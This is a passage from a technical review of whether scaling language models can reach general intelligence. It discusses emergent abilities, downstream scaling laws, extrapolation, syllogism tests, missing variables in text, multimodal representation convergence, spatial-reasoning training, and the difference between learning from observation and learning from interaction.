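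Early in training, the networks often assigned the edited images to the new class. On CIFAR-10, one type of network did so for over 40% of the images after 1,024 training steps, compared with 10% for random guessing. By the end of training, at 65,536 steps, the rate had often dropped below chance. The networks therefore relied most on covariance during about the first 2% of training.

For text, Belrose and colleagues proved that these statistics are equivalent to the frequencies of token combinations, so covariance corresponds to how often pairs of tokens occur together. They tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on sequences generated only from the frequencies of single tokens or adjacent pairs. The loss on these sequences reached a low point after 64 to 256 training steps, then rose until about step 1,024, probably because other features had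 displaced the simple frequencies. It later fell again in the larger models, which seem to have learned to infer a sequence's statistics from its earlier tokens.

A predictor that knows only the frequencies of adjacent pairs has a loss of 2.04 bits per byte on sequences generated from the pair frequencies in Pythia's corpus. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 nats per token for Chinchilla, or roughly 0.7 bits per byte if a token averages four bytes. The corpora differ, and using more distant pairs would reduce the first loss a little, but much of the improvement probably comes from structure that pair frequencies do not capture.

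However, learning higher-order structure does not necessarily require intelligence. A long legal notice that appears on thousands of websites is a high-order pattern that a model can memorise. *Position* (2026) also suggests that networks may really favour patterns that occur often, and that they learn simple statistics first because these describe many of those patterns. If so, a network would be late to learn skills that matter to people but are rare in the corpus.

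### Rare skills and average loss

Suppose predicting one token in 100,000 depends on the ability to complete a mathematical proof, and a model that acquires this ability lowers its loss on those tokens by 2 nats. Its average loss falls by only 0.00002 nats. Better predictions of forum slang, celebrity news and page layouts could lower the average by 0.1 nats, five thousand times as much, while the model barely improves at proofs.

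A model could lower its loss for a long time by learning mostly trivia, which complicates Branwen's argument that closing the last gap in loss requires intelligence. Some of that gap comes from mistakes about causes and intentions, but some comes from unfamiliar names, dates and writing habits. A perfect predictor might still need to reason well.

Curating the corpus changes the order in which a model learns skills. If developers raise the share of proof tokens to one in 100, the same skill lowers the average loss by 0.02 nats, a thousand times as much as before. In Michaud and colleagues' account, models learn skills in order of frequency. With an exponent of 0.34, a skill that becomes a thousand times more common moves about 170 times closer to the top of that order, so a model with about 170 times fewer parameters could learn it. This is probably one reason small recent models outperform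 much larger ones from a few years ago, although architectures and training methods have improved too.

How hard a skill is for people is a poor guide to its place in this order. Mathematical text is often easier to predict than a stranger's blog because each step restricts the next. Sorscher and colleagues reported in 2022 that keeping only the most informative examples can make error fall faster than a power law in dataset size. Slow improvement in a skill on general web text is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot learn it through prediction. But loss on web text does not predict that skill well either, and someone has to find or write the rare examples.

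### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks, including multi-step reasoning, on which small models scored no better than chance but models beyond a certain size scored much better. They called these abilities emergent. Loss had fallen smoothly over the same range of sizes, so the abilities did not seem predictable from loss.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring (*Agentic Large Language Models* summarises the dispute). Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 50% of tokens right answers 0.1% of questions correctly. At 80% it answers 11% correctly, and at 95% it answers 60%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale but the benchmark reports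 only whether the score has passed a threshold, so the result jumps from 0 to 1.

Scoring does not explain every case:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two sets of exam questions with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Performance still improved only after pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.
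- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among those with jumps that remain under continuous measures.
- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. On a continuous measure, their results on longer problems still fell into separate clusters.

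The dispute has therefore narrowed to individual tasks. If a task has a real threshold, researchers cannot locate it from the loss curve alone and have to wait until a model crosses it.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Researchers usually forecast benchmark scores in two steps, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes. They first predict loss from compute, then predict the score from the loss, often with an S-shaped curve that rises from chance to a ceiling. The second step is less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that scores followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

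Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by leaving out the loss. They predicted accuracy directly from compute $C$:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $Q$ is the fraction of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted separately to each benchmark. If accuracy starts at 50%, enough extra compute to halve the left-hand side raises it to 71%, and halving that side again raises it to 84%. Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the law to the smaller runs and used it to predict accuracy in runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

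This is good evidence that scaling improves measurable abilities predictably, at least over that range. But the fits left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so they do not test whether the law predicts when an ability first appears. The law also assumes that accuracy approaches 100% with unlimited compute, so it cannot be evidence against a ceiling.

Average loss also hides differences between models, since two models can have the same average but make their errors on different tokens. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast scores on 66 tasks from earlier scores and the probabilities a model gave to individual tokens. Given the first 20% of a training run, the network predicted later accuracy with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. S-shaped curves based on average loss had an error of 3.56 points, even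 though they used the true future loss. A version of the network given only average probabilities also did worse than the full one.

Differences in training data may explain part of that gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same pretraining data, even when their sizes and architectures differ. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on this finding. But Hu and colleagues fitted each S-shaped curve to runs on 24 different datasets, where the finding may not hold. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), which compares mixtures of training data, needed losses on over 200 separate sets of text to predict benchmark accuracy well.

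The link between loss and ability also appears outside language. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss were better at rejecting background events after further training. It cautions that this result does not show that loss predicts performance on arbitrary new physics questions. The same limit applies to language benchmarks, which measure only the tasks their designers chose. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that scores can also rise without more pretraining compute, because later training on instructions or human preferences changes them substantially.

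A model's loss is a useful guide to its ability when the data stay the same and the tasks resemble those already measured. Using loss to forecast general intelligence requires extrapolating to tasks that nobody has measured.

### Inside and outside the training examples

Marcus has argued since 1998 that networks generalise within the space around their training examples but have trouble beyond it. In *Breaking news*, he concludes that scaling will never lead to AGI, because there will always be cases that the data do not cover. He accepts that current models are not lookup tables and can generalise to some degree.

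One reply takes "beyond the training examples" literally, to mean outside their convex hull. The hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) calls a prediction interpolation if the new example lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside. For points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ training points, which is 11 trillion in 100 dimensions.

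Balestriero and colleagues also tested the features that a trained image network computes. When they used 10 of the 512 features, about 90% of test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30 features, only 1% did. Networks often classify images outside the hull correctly, so they routinely extrapolate successfully in this sense.

But this sense is too broad to answer Marcus. A new point on a circle always lies outside the polygon formed by the earlier points, even if it falls between two close neighbours, which most people would call a familiar case. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the last hidden layer of typical networks into a few dimensions and found that most test examples then lay inside the hull. He also concluded that being inside the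 hull does not seem to be what matters for generalisation.

Marcus's claim cannot be refuted if people decide that a case was outside the training space only after a model fails on it. A fair test has to specify in advance how the new cases differ from the training data.

### The syllogism experiments

In *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) ran such a test on Euler Net, a small image network for syllogisms. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, as in "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". Euler Net takes each premise as an image of two circles and predicts the relation in the conclusion. After training on 80,000 examples, it scored 99.8% on similar test images, but its accuracy fell to 56% when Dong and colleagues drew the circles with random sizes and positions.

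They then repeatedly generated new images, collected the network's mistakes and added them to its training data. Accuracy peaked at 97.8% after 19 rounds. On a further 14,000 problems covering all 24 valid types of syllogism, the network scored 76% overall, with 100% on 8 types and between 50% and 83% on the rest. The first drop supports Marcus. The recovery shows that more varied data can restore much of the lost accuracy, although each round covered only the kinds of input that the researchers had thought to generate.

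Dong and colleagues tested two language models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano, on all 256 forms of syllogism, valid or not. The models had to decide whether the premises and conclusion could all be true together, and explain why. The terms were ordinary words, joined words such as "City_Socrates", single letters or long random strings.

| Terms | GPT-5-nano: correct decisions | GPT-5-nano: also correctly explained | GPT-5: correct decisions | GPT-5: also correctly explained |
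|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 250 | 160 | 255 | 239 |
| Joined words | 252 | 230 | 255 | 234 |
| Single letters | 250 | 226 | 251 | 236 |
| Random strings | 247 | 222 | 256 | 231 |

GPT-5 made all 256 decisions correctly with random strings, so it did not depend on familiar words, but 25 of its explanations were wrong. Dong and colleagues count these errors as a failure to reach symbolic-level reasoning, which requires a system to judge every valid syllogism correctly and construct a counterexample to every invalid one. They do not explain how they graded the explanations, although the difference between GPT-5's two scores depends entirely on that grading.

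Cross-entropy training can keep lowering a model's loss after its accuracy reaches 100%. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 60% already chooses correctly, but its loss is still 0.51 nats. They are therefore wrong that learning stops at 100% accuracy, which is their reason for arguing that more training could not close the gap. They also argue that a model cannot give a probability of 100% to both "all A are C" and "some A are C", although both follow from the same premises. This limit applies to the probabilities of writing a particular word next, so a model that judges each conclusion separately can accept both.

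The experiment cannot show that scaling has reached a limit, because Dong and colleagues did not vary GPT-5's training data or compute. The two models differ in size, but probably in other ways too. Earlier tests by the same group suggest improvement, with best scores for correct decisions and explanations of 46.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 82.4% for GPT-4o, compared with 93.4% for GPT-5. That trend does not isolate the effect of scale either, and the results do not show how later models would perform.

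The test is also a weak test of Marcus's claim about language models, because logic textbooks have listed the valid forms for centuries and GPT-5's training data almost certainly covered them. The test measures whether a model applies a known system of rules without mistakes. People often make mistakes on syllogisms too, so a definition of general intelligence based on human performance would not require perfect scores.

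## Whether text alone leaves out structure that intelligence needs

A model's mistakes with syllogisms do not come from gaps in its training text, but people describe much of the physical world far less completely than they describe logic. According to a second form of the dimensionality argument, a text corpus is a low-dimensional record of a higher-dimensional world, and scale cannot recover a variable that nobody recorded.

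According to the theory of scaling exponents, loss falls faster with scale when the data has a lower dimension. The concern in the dimensionality argument is that a corpus may have a low dimension, and so be easier to learn, because it leaves so much out.

### What a missing variable costs

Suppose an outcome is $y = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have an average of zero and a variance of 1. A corpus records $x_1$ and $y$ for many cases but never $x_2$, and a model has to predict $y$ from $x_1$. If the two variables are independent, knowing $x_1$ does not help predict $x_2$. The best prediction is then $x_1$ itself, with an average squared error of 1. More parameters and examples can bring the model's average error closer to 1 but not below it.

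Suppose the variables are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. The best guess for $x_2$ is $\rho x_1$, so the best prediction of $y$ is $(1+\rho)x_1$, and the remaining error is $1-\rho^2$.

| Correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Best prediction of $y$ | Error floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x_1$ | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | $1.5x_1$ | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | $1.9x_1$ | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | $1.99x_1$ | 0.02 |

The corpus omits the same variable in every row, but the effect ranges from severe to negligible. The argument therefore depends on how well the omitted information can be inferred from the text. A moderate correlation does not help much, since a correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the error.

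Text can also contain many weak clues to the same fact. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, but the corpus includes $n$ reports of $x_2$ for each case, each with an independent error of variance 1. Combining them lowers the floor to $1/(1+n)$, which is 0.09 with ten reports. But if the reports also share an error of variance 1, perhaps because all the writers overlook the same thing, the floor never falls below 0.5. More text makes up for random omissions but not for shared ones, such as facts people rarely write down because everyone around them already knows them.

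Two variables can together determine an outcome that neither helps predict alone, as when $y$ is the product of two independent coin flips, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each worth $+1$ or $-1$. Liang (2026), in *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, calls such information synergistic and gives the example of sarcasm, which listeners may recognise only because the speaker's words and expression disagree. He contrasts it with redundant information, which several modalities share, and unique information, which only one contains. Text can replace another modality only to the extent that their information is redundant.

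A language model's loss curve cannot show how much structure text leaves out. An unrecorded variable that affects what people write next adds to the irreducible loss $E$. If the variable has no effect on the text, it has no effect on the loss either, and a model could reach $E$ without representing it.

The example is also limited because text can state rules as well as values. If a book contains the equation $y = x_1 + x_2$ but no measurement of $x_2$, a reader who gets $x_2$ from a sensor can still predict $y$ exactly. The missing-variable argument is therefore less convincing for general laws, which people have written down at length, than for facts about particular situations and for skills that people can't put into words.

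### LeCun's comparison with a child

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the best-known version of the argument. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimates that all the text on the internet amounts to roughly $10^{14}$ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. He says a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through vision alone.

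A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes per second, they have sent about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ bytes in that time.

LeCun (2024) had used quite different numbers in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*. He assumed two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes per second.

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
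|---|---|---|
| Training text | $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes | $10^{14}$ bytes |
| Rate of visual data | 20 megabytes per second | About 2 megabytes per second, implied by the total |
| Child's visual data by age four | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ bytes | About $10^{14}$ bytes |
| Child's data relative to the text | About 50 times as much | About the same |

The child's advantage disappeared between the two versions because the text figure grew fivefold and the visual rate fell tenfold. Some estimates of the optic nerve's capacity are lower still, at 1 to 10 megabits per second. These would give the child between $7 \times 10^{12}$ and $7 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, less than the text.

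Even an exact count would not show how much anyone can learn from the data. At 2 megabytes per second, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes and learns almost nothing. Text is less redundant, but Branwen's figure of 0.7 bits per character for human readers is still under a tenth of what computers often use to store a character. Data without redundancy can also be useless, since the random static on an untuned television cannot be compressed and contains nothing to learn. In the two-variable example, recording $x_1$ a million times leaves the floor at 1, while measuring $x_2$ once removes the error for that case.

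LeCun accepts that video is redundant but says it is dense with information about how the world works, such as gravity and how objects move. That is plausible, but the number of bytes in video does not show how much of this information it contains.

LeCun's argument about prediction is more substantial. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he points out that a language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. A camera panning across a room will reveal details that no model could have predicted, and a model that has to predict every pixel produces a blurry average. His alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns an abstract description of a scene and predicts how that description will change.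 So he does not think developers can fix language models just by cutting video into tokens and adding it to the training data.

LeCun illustrates abstraction with the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and quantity, without the position or velocity of any molecule. This example weakens the simplest form of the missing-variable argument, because a record can leave out almost everything about a system and still support accurate predictions. An omission matters only if it affects the outcome at the level of detail someone needs.

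LeCun also points out that any ten-year-old can clear a dinner table better than any robot can. The same 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the weaknesses of language models, but that list has not held up well. In a later debate reported by The Decoder, the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown pointed to models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data, and said he saw no sign of saturation. The physical examples have held up better, as one would expect from the missing-variable argument, because mathematics is largely written down and the skill of clearing a table is not. But a household robot also needs good hands and experience of its own movements, so the lack of one does not by itself show that text is insufficient.

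### How much of the world is in language

One reply is that people have already done the abstraction. Words such as "pressure", "temperature" and "promise" name variables that people have long found useful. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) traces this view to a 2023 suggestion by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that text may make other modalities redundant because language captures the part of the world that matters to humans. If so, the correlation in the example would be close to 1 for most of what people care about.

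Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which models trained only on text answered questions about images, solved visual puzzles and helped to control robots. Liang also cites work showing that language models have some knowledge of visual structure without having seen an image. These results show that text carries a good deal of information about the visible world, but they don't establish that it carries all the information a task might require.

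Another reply is that people who are deaf and blind from birth can learn a language through touch and reason in it, even though they receive neither images nor speech. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* therefore argues that comparisons between models and sighted children should also include blind and deafblind people, and should count the images in a model's training data as well as the text.

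The intelligence of deafblind people is good evidence against the idea that intelligence needs $10^{14}$ bytes of visual data. It is weaker evidence that text is enough, because deafblind people still touch objects, move around and feel the results of what they do. From this they may learn the same basic facts about space and solid objects that other people learn largely from sight, but a model trained only on text has no physical experience to learn from.

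### Whether different modalities lead to the same representation

If text and images describe the same world, models trained separately on each might learn to represent it in the same way. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks grow and train on more data, their internal representations converge on a common one, whatever modality they learn from. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If they are right, it would hardly matter which modality developers scaled.

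Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to the image's caption. They then matched captions to their images and measured how much the two lists overlapped. A score of 1 means the lists always match, and chance would give about 0.01. More capable language models agreed better with vision models.

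Later work has supported a modest version of this result. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that vision and language models share semantic structure that reflects subtle distinctions in human judgements. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2023 study that linked existing vision and language models with a simple linear transformation, which suggests that language training had already produced much of the structure needed to use images.

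The disagreement is about how fine the shared structure is. With only 1,024 examples, two models can pick the same neighbours just because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with much larger collections. For one pair of models, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 examples to 0.008 with 15 million, which is still far above chance but means the lists had almost nothing in common. Pairs of models from the same modality kept their agreement as the collection grew. Agreement between modalities also held steady when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of examples instead of the nearest ten, so the models did share broad categories.

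An example from Koepke and colleagues shows why fine-grained agreement between vision and language models disappears. For a captioned photograph of a car, the vision model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. This illustrates the missing-variable argument, because the caption never recorded the pose and no language model, however large, could recover it from the caption. Koepke and colleagues also found that neither stronger language models nor richer captions closed the gap.

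In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected similarity scores for the agreement that unrelated representations would show by chance. They then found little evidence that the overall arrangement of representations converges as models grow, but neighbouring examples still tended to match. Koepke and colleagues reply that in a collection of about a thousand examples, even the ten nearest neighbours reflect only coarse categories. Both groups reject full convergence and differ mainly over whether to call the remaining agreement local or coarse.

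Whether better language models still move closer to vision models depends partly on the captions used to compare them. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levelled off for recent models on the original Wikipedia data. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* and found only a weak to moderate trend on short, noisy captions. On detailed descriptions written by people, a model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, had a correlation of 0.66 with its agreement with a vision model. The correlation was still 0.59 after another language model had shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length. How clean and informative the captions are therefore seems to matter more than their length.

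In the same study, vision and language models reached an overlap above 0.3 with good captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. Language models' agreement with vision models correlated strongly with their scores on science questions but not significantly with their scores on school mathematics problems. A language model can therefore improve at mathematics without becoming more like a vision model. Herbst and colleagues used only 1,024 examples at a time, so they did not address the objection that fine agreement disappears in larger collections.

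These experiments make it hard to argue that text contains almost nothing about the visible world, or that modality makes no difference. But every test of this kind pairs an image with a caption that someone wrote to describe it, so it measures agreement about things people chose to mention and probably overstates how much language reveals about everything else.

### Why adding images may not be enough

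Developers now train leading models on images as well as text, and often on audio and video too, so the objection to training on a single modality no longer applies to the strongest systems. It still applies to the older text-only models behind most published scaling laws. Critics of current systems need to show that the combination of modalities also leaves something out.

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, argues in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that general intelligence must include solving physical problems such as repairing a car or untying a knot, and that symbols cannot fully represent these problems.

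Spiegel begins with an experiment often cited as evidence that language models build models of the world. Researchers trained a transformer on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that they could read the state of the board from its internal activations. Spiegel replies that Othello is a special case because the moves completely determine the state of the board, and that there is no reason to think sentences determine the state of the physical world in the same way. He points out that someone can play Othello with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor with them.

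The Othello model also shows that recording enough information does not guarantee that a model will use it properly. Later analysis found that it had learned shortcuts, such as treating one square as empty if another appeared earlier in the list of moves. These shortcuts worked on many games but not on all possible ones. Spiegel expects next-token prediction to favour shortcuts whenever they are easier to learn than the process that produced the data. This concern is reasonable, but he calls his stronger claim, that language models mostly memorise abstract rules about symbols, a conjecture.

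He then gives several reasons why joining modalities may not solve the problem:

- **One-to-many relations.** One image has many good descriptions, and a robot can carry out one instruction in many ways. Early methods that pushed matching images and text towards the same representation ignored this.
- **Scattered meaning.** Newer systems map all their inputs into a shared space but rely on a separate decoder for each modality to fill in the details, so a concept may not mean the same thing in each.
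- **Arbitrary divisions.** People read words with the same eyes that they use to look at objects. Treating text and images as separate streams may hide what they have in common.
- **Borrowed concepts.** Models learn from the concepts that people have already formed, and may not learn how to form new ones.

Spiegel would instead put embodiment and interaction first. A system would use one perceptual process for text, images and video, and one action process for writing, moving and handling objects. Which modalities a system records is a separate question from whether acting teaches it something that watching cannot.

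His criticisms apply most clearly to systems assembled from separately trained parts. Developers can address some of them without giving the system a body, for example by training one network on text and images from the start. He offers no experiment in which a multimodal model stops improving, and he limits his prediction of failure to the near term. The essay gives good reasons to doubt that adding modalities is enough, but it doesn't show that there is a limit to what more data and better integration could achieve.

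### Scaling with more than one modality

Power laws also describe training on data other than text. In 2020, Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws with floors to transformers trained on images, video, mathematics, and combinations of images and text. The best model size grew with compute with a similar exponent in every domain, about 0.7, compared with the 0.5 implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' later rule for text. These results showed that the same training method could improve on very different data, but image loss and text loss measure different things, so reductions in the two are not comparable amounts of progress.

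In 2023, Aghajanyan and colleagues added an interaction term to the usual scaling law to measure whether two modalities trained together lower each other's loss or compete for the model's capacity. They found both effects, depending on model size and the amount of data. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text together outperformed models trained on each alone.

In 2025, Shukor and colleagues compared 457 models trained on images and text from the start. The models followed scaling laws similar to those for text, with exponents that varied slightly with the type of data. Networks that processed both modalities together from the first layer did as well as networks with a separate image encoder. This partly answers Spiegel's complaint about separate parts, since developers can remove the separate encoder without making scaling less effective.

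A new modality can lower the floor on loss and still require a lot of data and compute to learn. If text and images behaved like independent parts of a product manifold, the part with the largest dimension would eventually determine how fast total loss falls with scale. A developer who added video might then see total loss improve more slowly, even though the model could now learn things that were missing from text.

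Spatial reasoning is a useful test because it depends on information that captions often omit. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several existing multimodal models on about eight million extra examples, with questions about distances, the relative positions of objects and how a scene would look from elsewhere. They named these models SenseNova-SI. The table gives percentage scores for the best one, which is based on InternVL3, an open model with eight billion parameters.

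| Test | Chance | Before extra training | After extra training | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench: videos of rooms | 34.0 | 42.1 | 68.8 | 55.0 | 79.2 |
| MMSI-Bench: several images per question | 25.0 | 28.0 | 43.3 | 41.8 | 97.2 |
| MindCube: partly hidden scenes | 33.0 | 41.5 | 85.7 | 56.3 | 94.5 |
| SITE: a mixture of over thirty datasets | 0.0 | 41.1 | 47.7 | 61.9 | 67.5 |

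InternVL3 had already trained on both images and text, but it scored only 3 points above chance on MMSI-Bench before the extra training, so access to images was not enough. Adding relevant examples raised all four scores, and a fairly small model overtook GPT-5 on three of the tests. Much of the original weakness therefore came from a shortage of such data rather than a fixed limit of multimodal training.

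The gains were uneven. The largest was on MindCube, which had supplied some of the training questions, though not the ones used in the test. On MMSI-Bench, whose questions experts had written individually, the trained model still scored more than 50 points below humans. It could also answer some questions without vision, scoring 52.5% on MindCube with the images removed, well above the 33% expected from guessing. It scored much higher with the images, so it did use them, but benchmark scores alone can overstate visual understanding.

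Some of what the models learned transferred to other tasks. In separate experiments, training on the relation between first-person and outside views of a scene improved maze pathfinding. The main model also got better at controlling a simulated robot arm without further training for that task. With the standard instructions, its success rate on spatial tasks rose from 10.4% to 16.6%, though GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, achieved 37.5%.

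Cai and colleagues report that the gains gradually diminished as they added data, and they doubt that more data alone will produce human-level spatial intelligence. Their results do not separate diminishing returns from saturation. They fitted no scaling law that could locate a floor, and each curve held model size fixed as the data grew, which makes flattening likely in any case. The two- and eight-billion-parameter versions had similar trends on most skills but diverged sharply on questions about changes of viewpoint. Cai and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to learn that skill, so model size may explain part of the apparent limit there.

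Cai and colleagues also tried to improve spatial reasoning by training models to write out their steps in words, a method that works well for mathematics. This was not reliably better than adding more spatial questions and answers, and the longer explanations often contained contradictions. Reinforcement learning did not help either, and lowered one model's score from 49.2% to 43.1%. They suggest that long passages of text may be a poor medium for reasoning about space, even for a model that can process images.

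## Whether recorded data can replace interaction

A dataset that combined text, images and video would still contain only what other people did and what happened next. Some critics think this limits a model more than any missing modality does, because a learner has to see the results of its own actions.

### Observing is different from intervening

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with the same disease, half serious cases and half mild. Its doctors give a new drug mostly to the patients with serious cases.

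| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 20 of 40 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Mild | 9 of 10 (90%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| All | 29 of 50 (58%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 20 points in both groups. Patients who took it still recovered less often overall, because they were sicker to begin with. If $X$ is recovery and $A$ is taking the drug, then $P(X \mid A) = 0.58$. The interventional distribution describes what would happen if someone gave the drug to every patient, whatever their condition:

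$$P(X \mid do(A)) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.70.$$

Withholding the drug from everyone would give 0.50.

If the records don't mention severity, a model minimizes its loss by predicting 58% for treated patients, but that figure is a bad guide to treatment, however many records the model has. If the records include severity, the model could calculate the 70%, but only by assuming that nothing else influenced both the doctors' choices and the recoveries. The totals alone don't rule out other explanations, since a slightly harmful drug that doctors gave out at random would produce the same two percentages.

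### The argument that developers scale the wrong thing

Leon Lang applies this distinction to language models in a short LessWrong post, *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*. The post starts from reports that larger pretrained models were gaining less ability than people had hoped, but a new study of scaling laws for models of the world prompted Lang to write it. He argues that a model trained to predict a static internet later has to deal with users and the world, so it needs to know the consequences of its own actions. If developers could train models to predict what happens during ongoing interaction, he thinks scaling should drive further progress. Lang offers no experiment and says a brief conversation could change his mind.

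The comments below the post raise several objections:

- The debate about barriers to scaling concerns whether developers will keep getting similar returns from what they already do. Interaction is one untested alternative among several, along with synthetic data and more computation at the time of answering.
- The study that prompted the post also used a fixed, previously recorded dataset.
- Learning to act takes reinforcement learning, which uses data far less efficiently than predicting text does. Text is also a very dense source of the abstractions that people have built up over centuries.

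The first objection is fair, but it does not refute Lang's main point, because a plateau in pretraining would not imply a plateau in every method that uses language models. Experiments with reinforcement learning have since provided some evidence on the data-efficiency objection.

Another commenter adds an older argument, crediting it to a writer called Tailcalled. A model that predicts text imitates the people who wrote it, so their intelligence limits the model's. A model that predicts future sensory input has no such limit, because it predicts reality more directly.

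Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in 2025 for an "era of experience". *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the view that learning from interaction and its outcomes can develop abilities beyond imitation. The standard precedent is AlphaZero. The earlier AlphaGo began by imitating human games of Go, while AlphaZero started without them and became stronger by playing only against itself. This is experimental evidence that a learner can do without human examples, but board games have fixed rules and an unambiguous winner. Shen and colleagues point out that a language model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward, so in practice its training starts with human text.

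A learner may also need data gathered in response to its own mistakes. Suppose a model imitates an expert but departs from what the expert would do on 1% of steps. Over 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of departing at least once. It may then reach a situation the expert never got into, so the records contain no example of how to recover. A larger corpus would cover more such situations, but nobody can know which ones the model needs until it has made its mistakes.

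### Two broader cases against static data

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) generalizes the problem in the hospital example. Different causal structures can produce identical observations, so no method that uses the observations alone can determine what an intervention would do. Thomas uses this standard theorem to argue against the Platonic representation hypothesis, since a representation shared by all large models could still lack the information needed to predict interventions.

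Thomas then argues, more controversially, that a network's architecture, vocabulary and maximum context length define a family of possible functions, and that training only selects among them. In his view, discovering some errors would require a new family, which today only engineers can create. He concludes that progress towards AGI, which he defines as the unbounded creation of explanatory knowledge, is limited by theory and not by data or scale.

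The theorem doesn't establish this conclusion. A fixed family can be enormous, and people learn new theories without acquiring a different kind of brain. Reinforcement learning adjusts parameters within the same family too, so if Thomas is right, experience would not be enough either.

In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue that developers are running out of independent checks from the environment on whether text is true, rather than running out of text. A model that perfectly imitated human writing would inherit human concepts, and it would need evidence from outside language to show that a new concept was better. They also argue that unreliable environments cancel out much of an agent's ability in long tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability $\delta$, a task of $k$ steps succeeds with probability at most $\delta^k$. For six steps, that limit is 53% when $\delta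 = 0.9$ and 26% when $\delta = 0.8$.

That bound assumes no retries. One independent retry per step would raise the 53% to 94%. Ding and Wang propose commercial supply chains as a good source of verifiable experience because people can check whether payments clear and shipments arrive. Both work at Alibaba, which runs commercial marketplaces, so the proposal needs independent testing. They describe experiments and say they would withdraw their position if these failed, but so far their case rests on arguments and on formal results that require strong assumptions.

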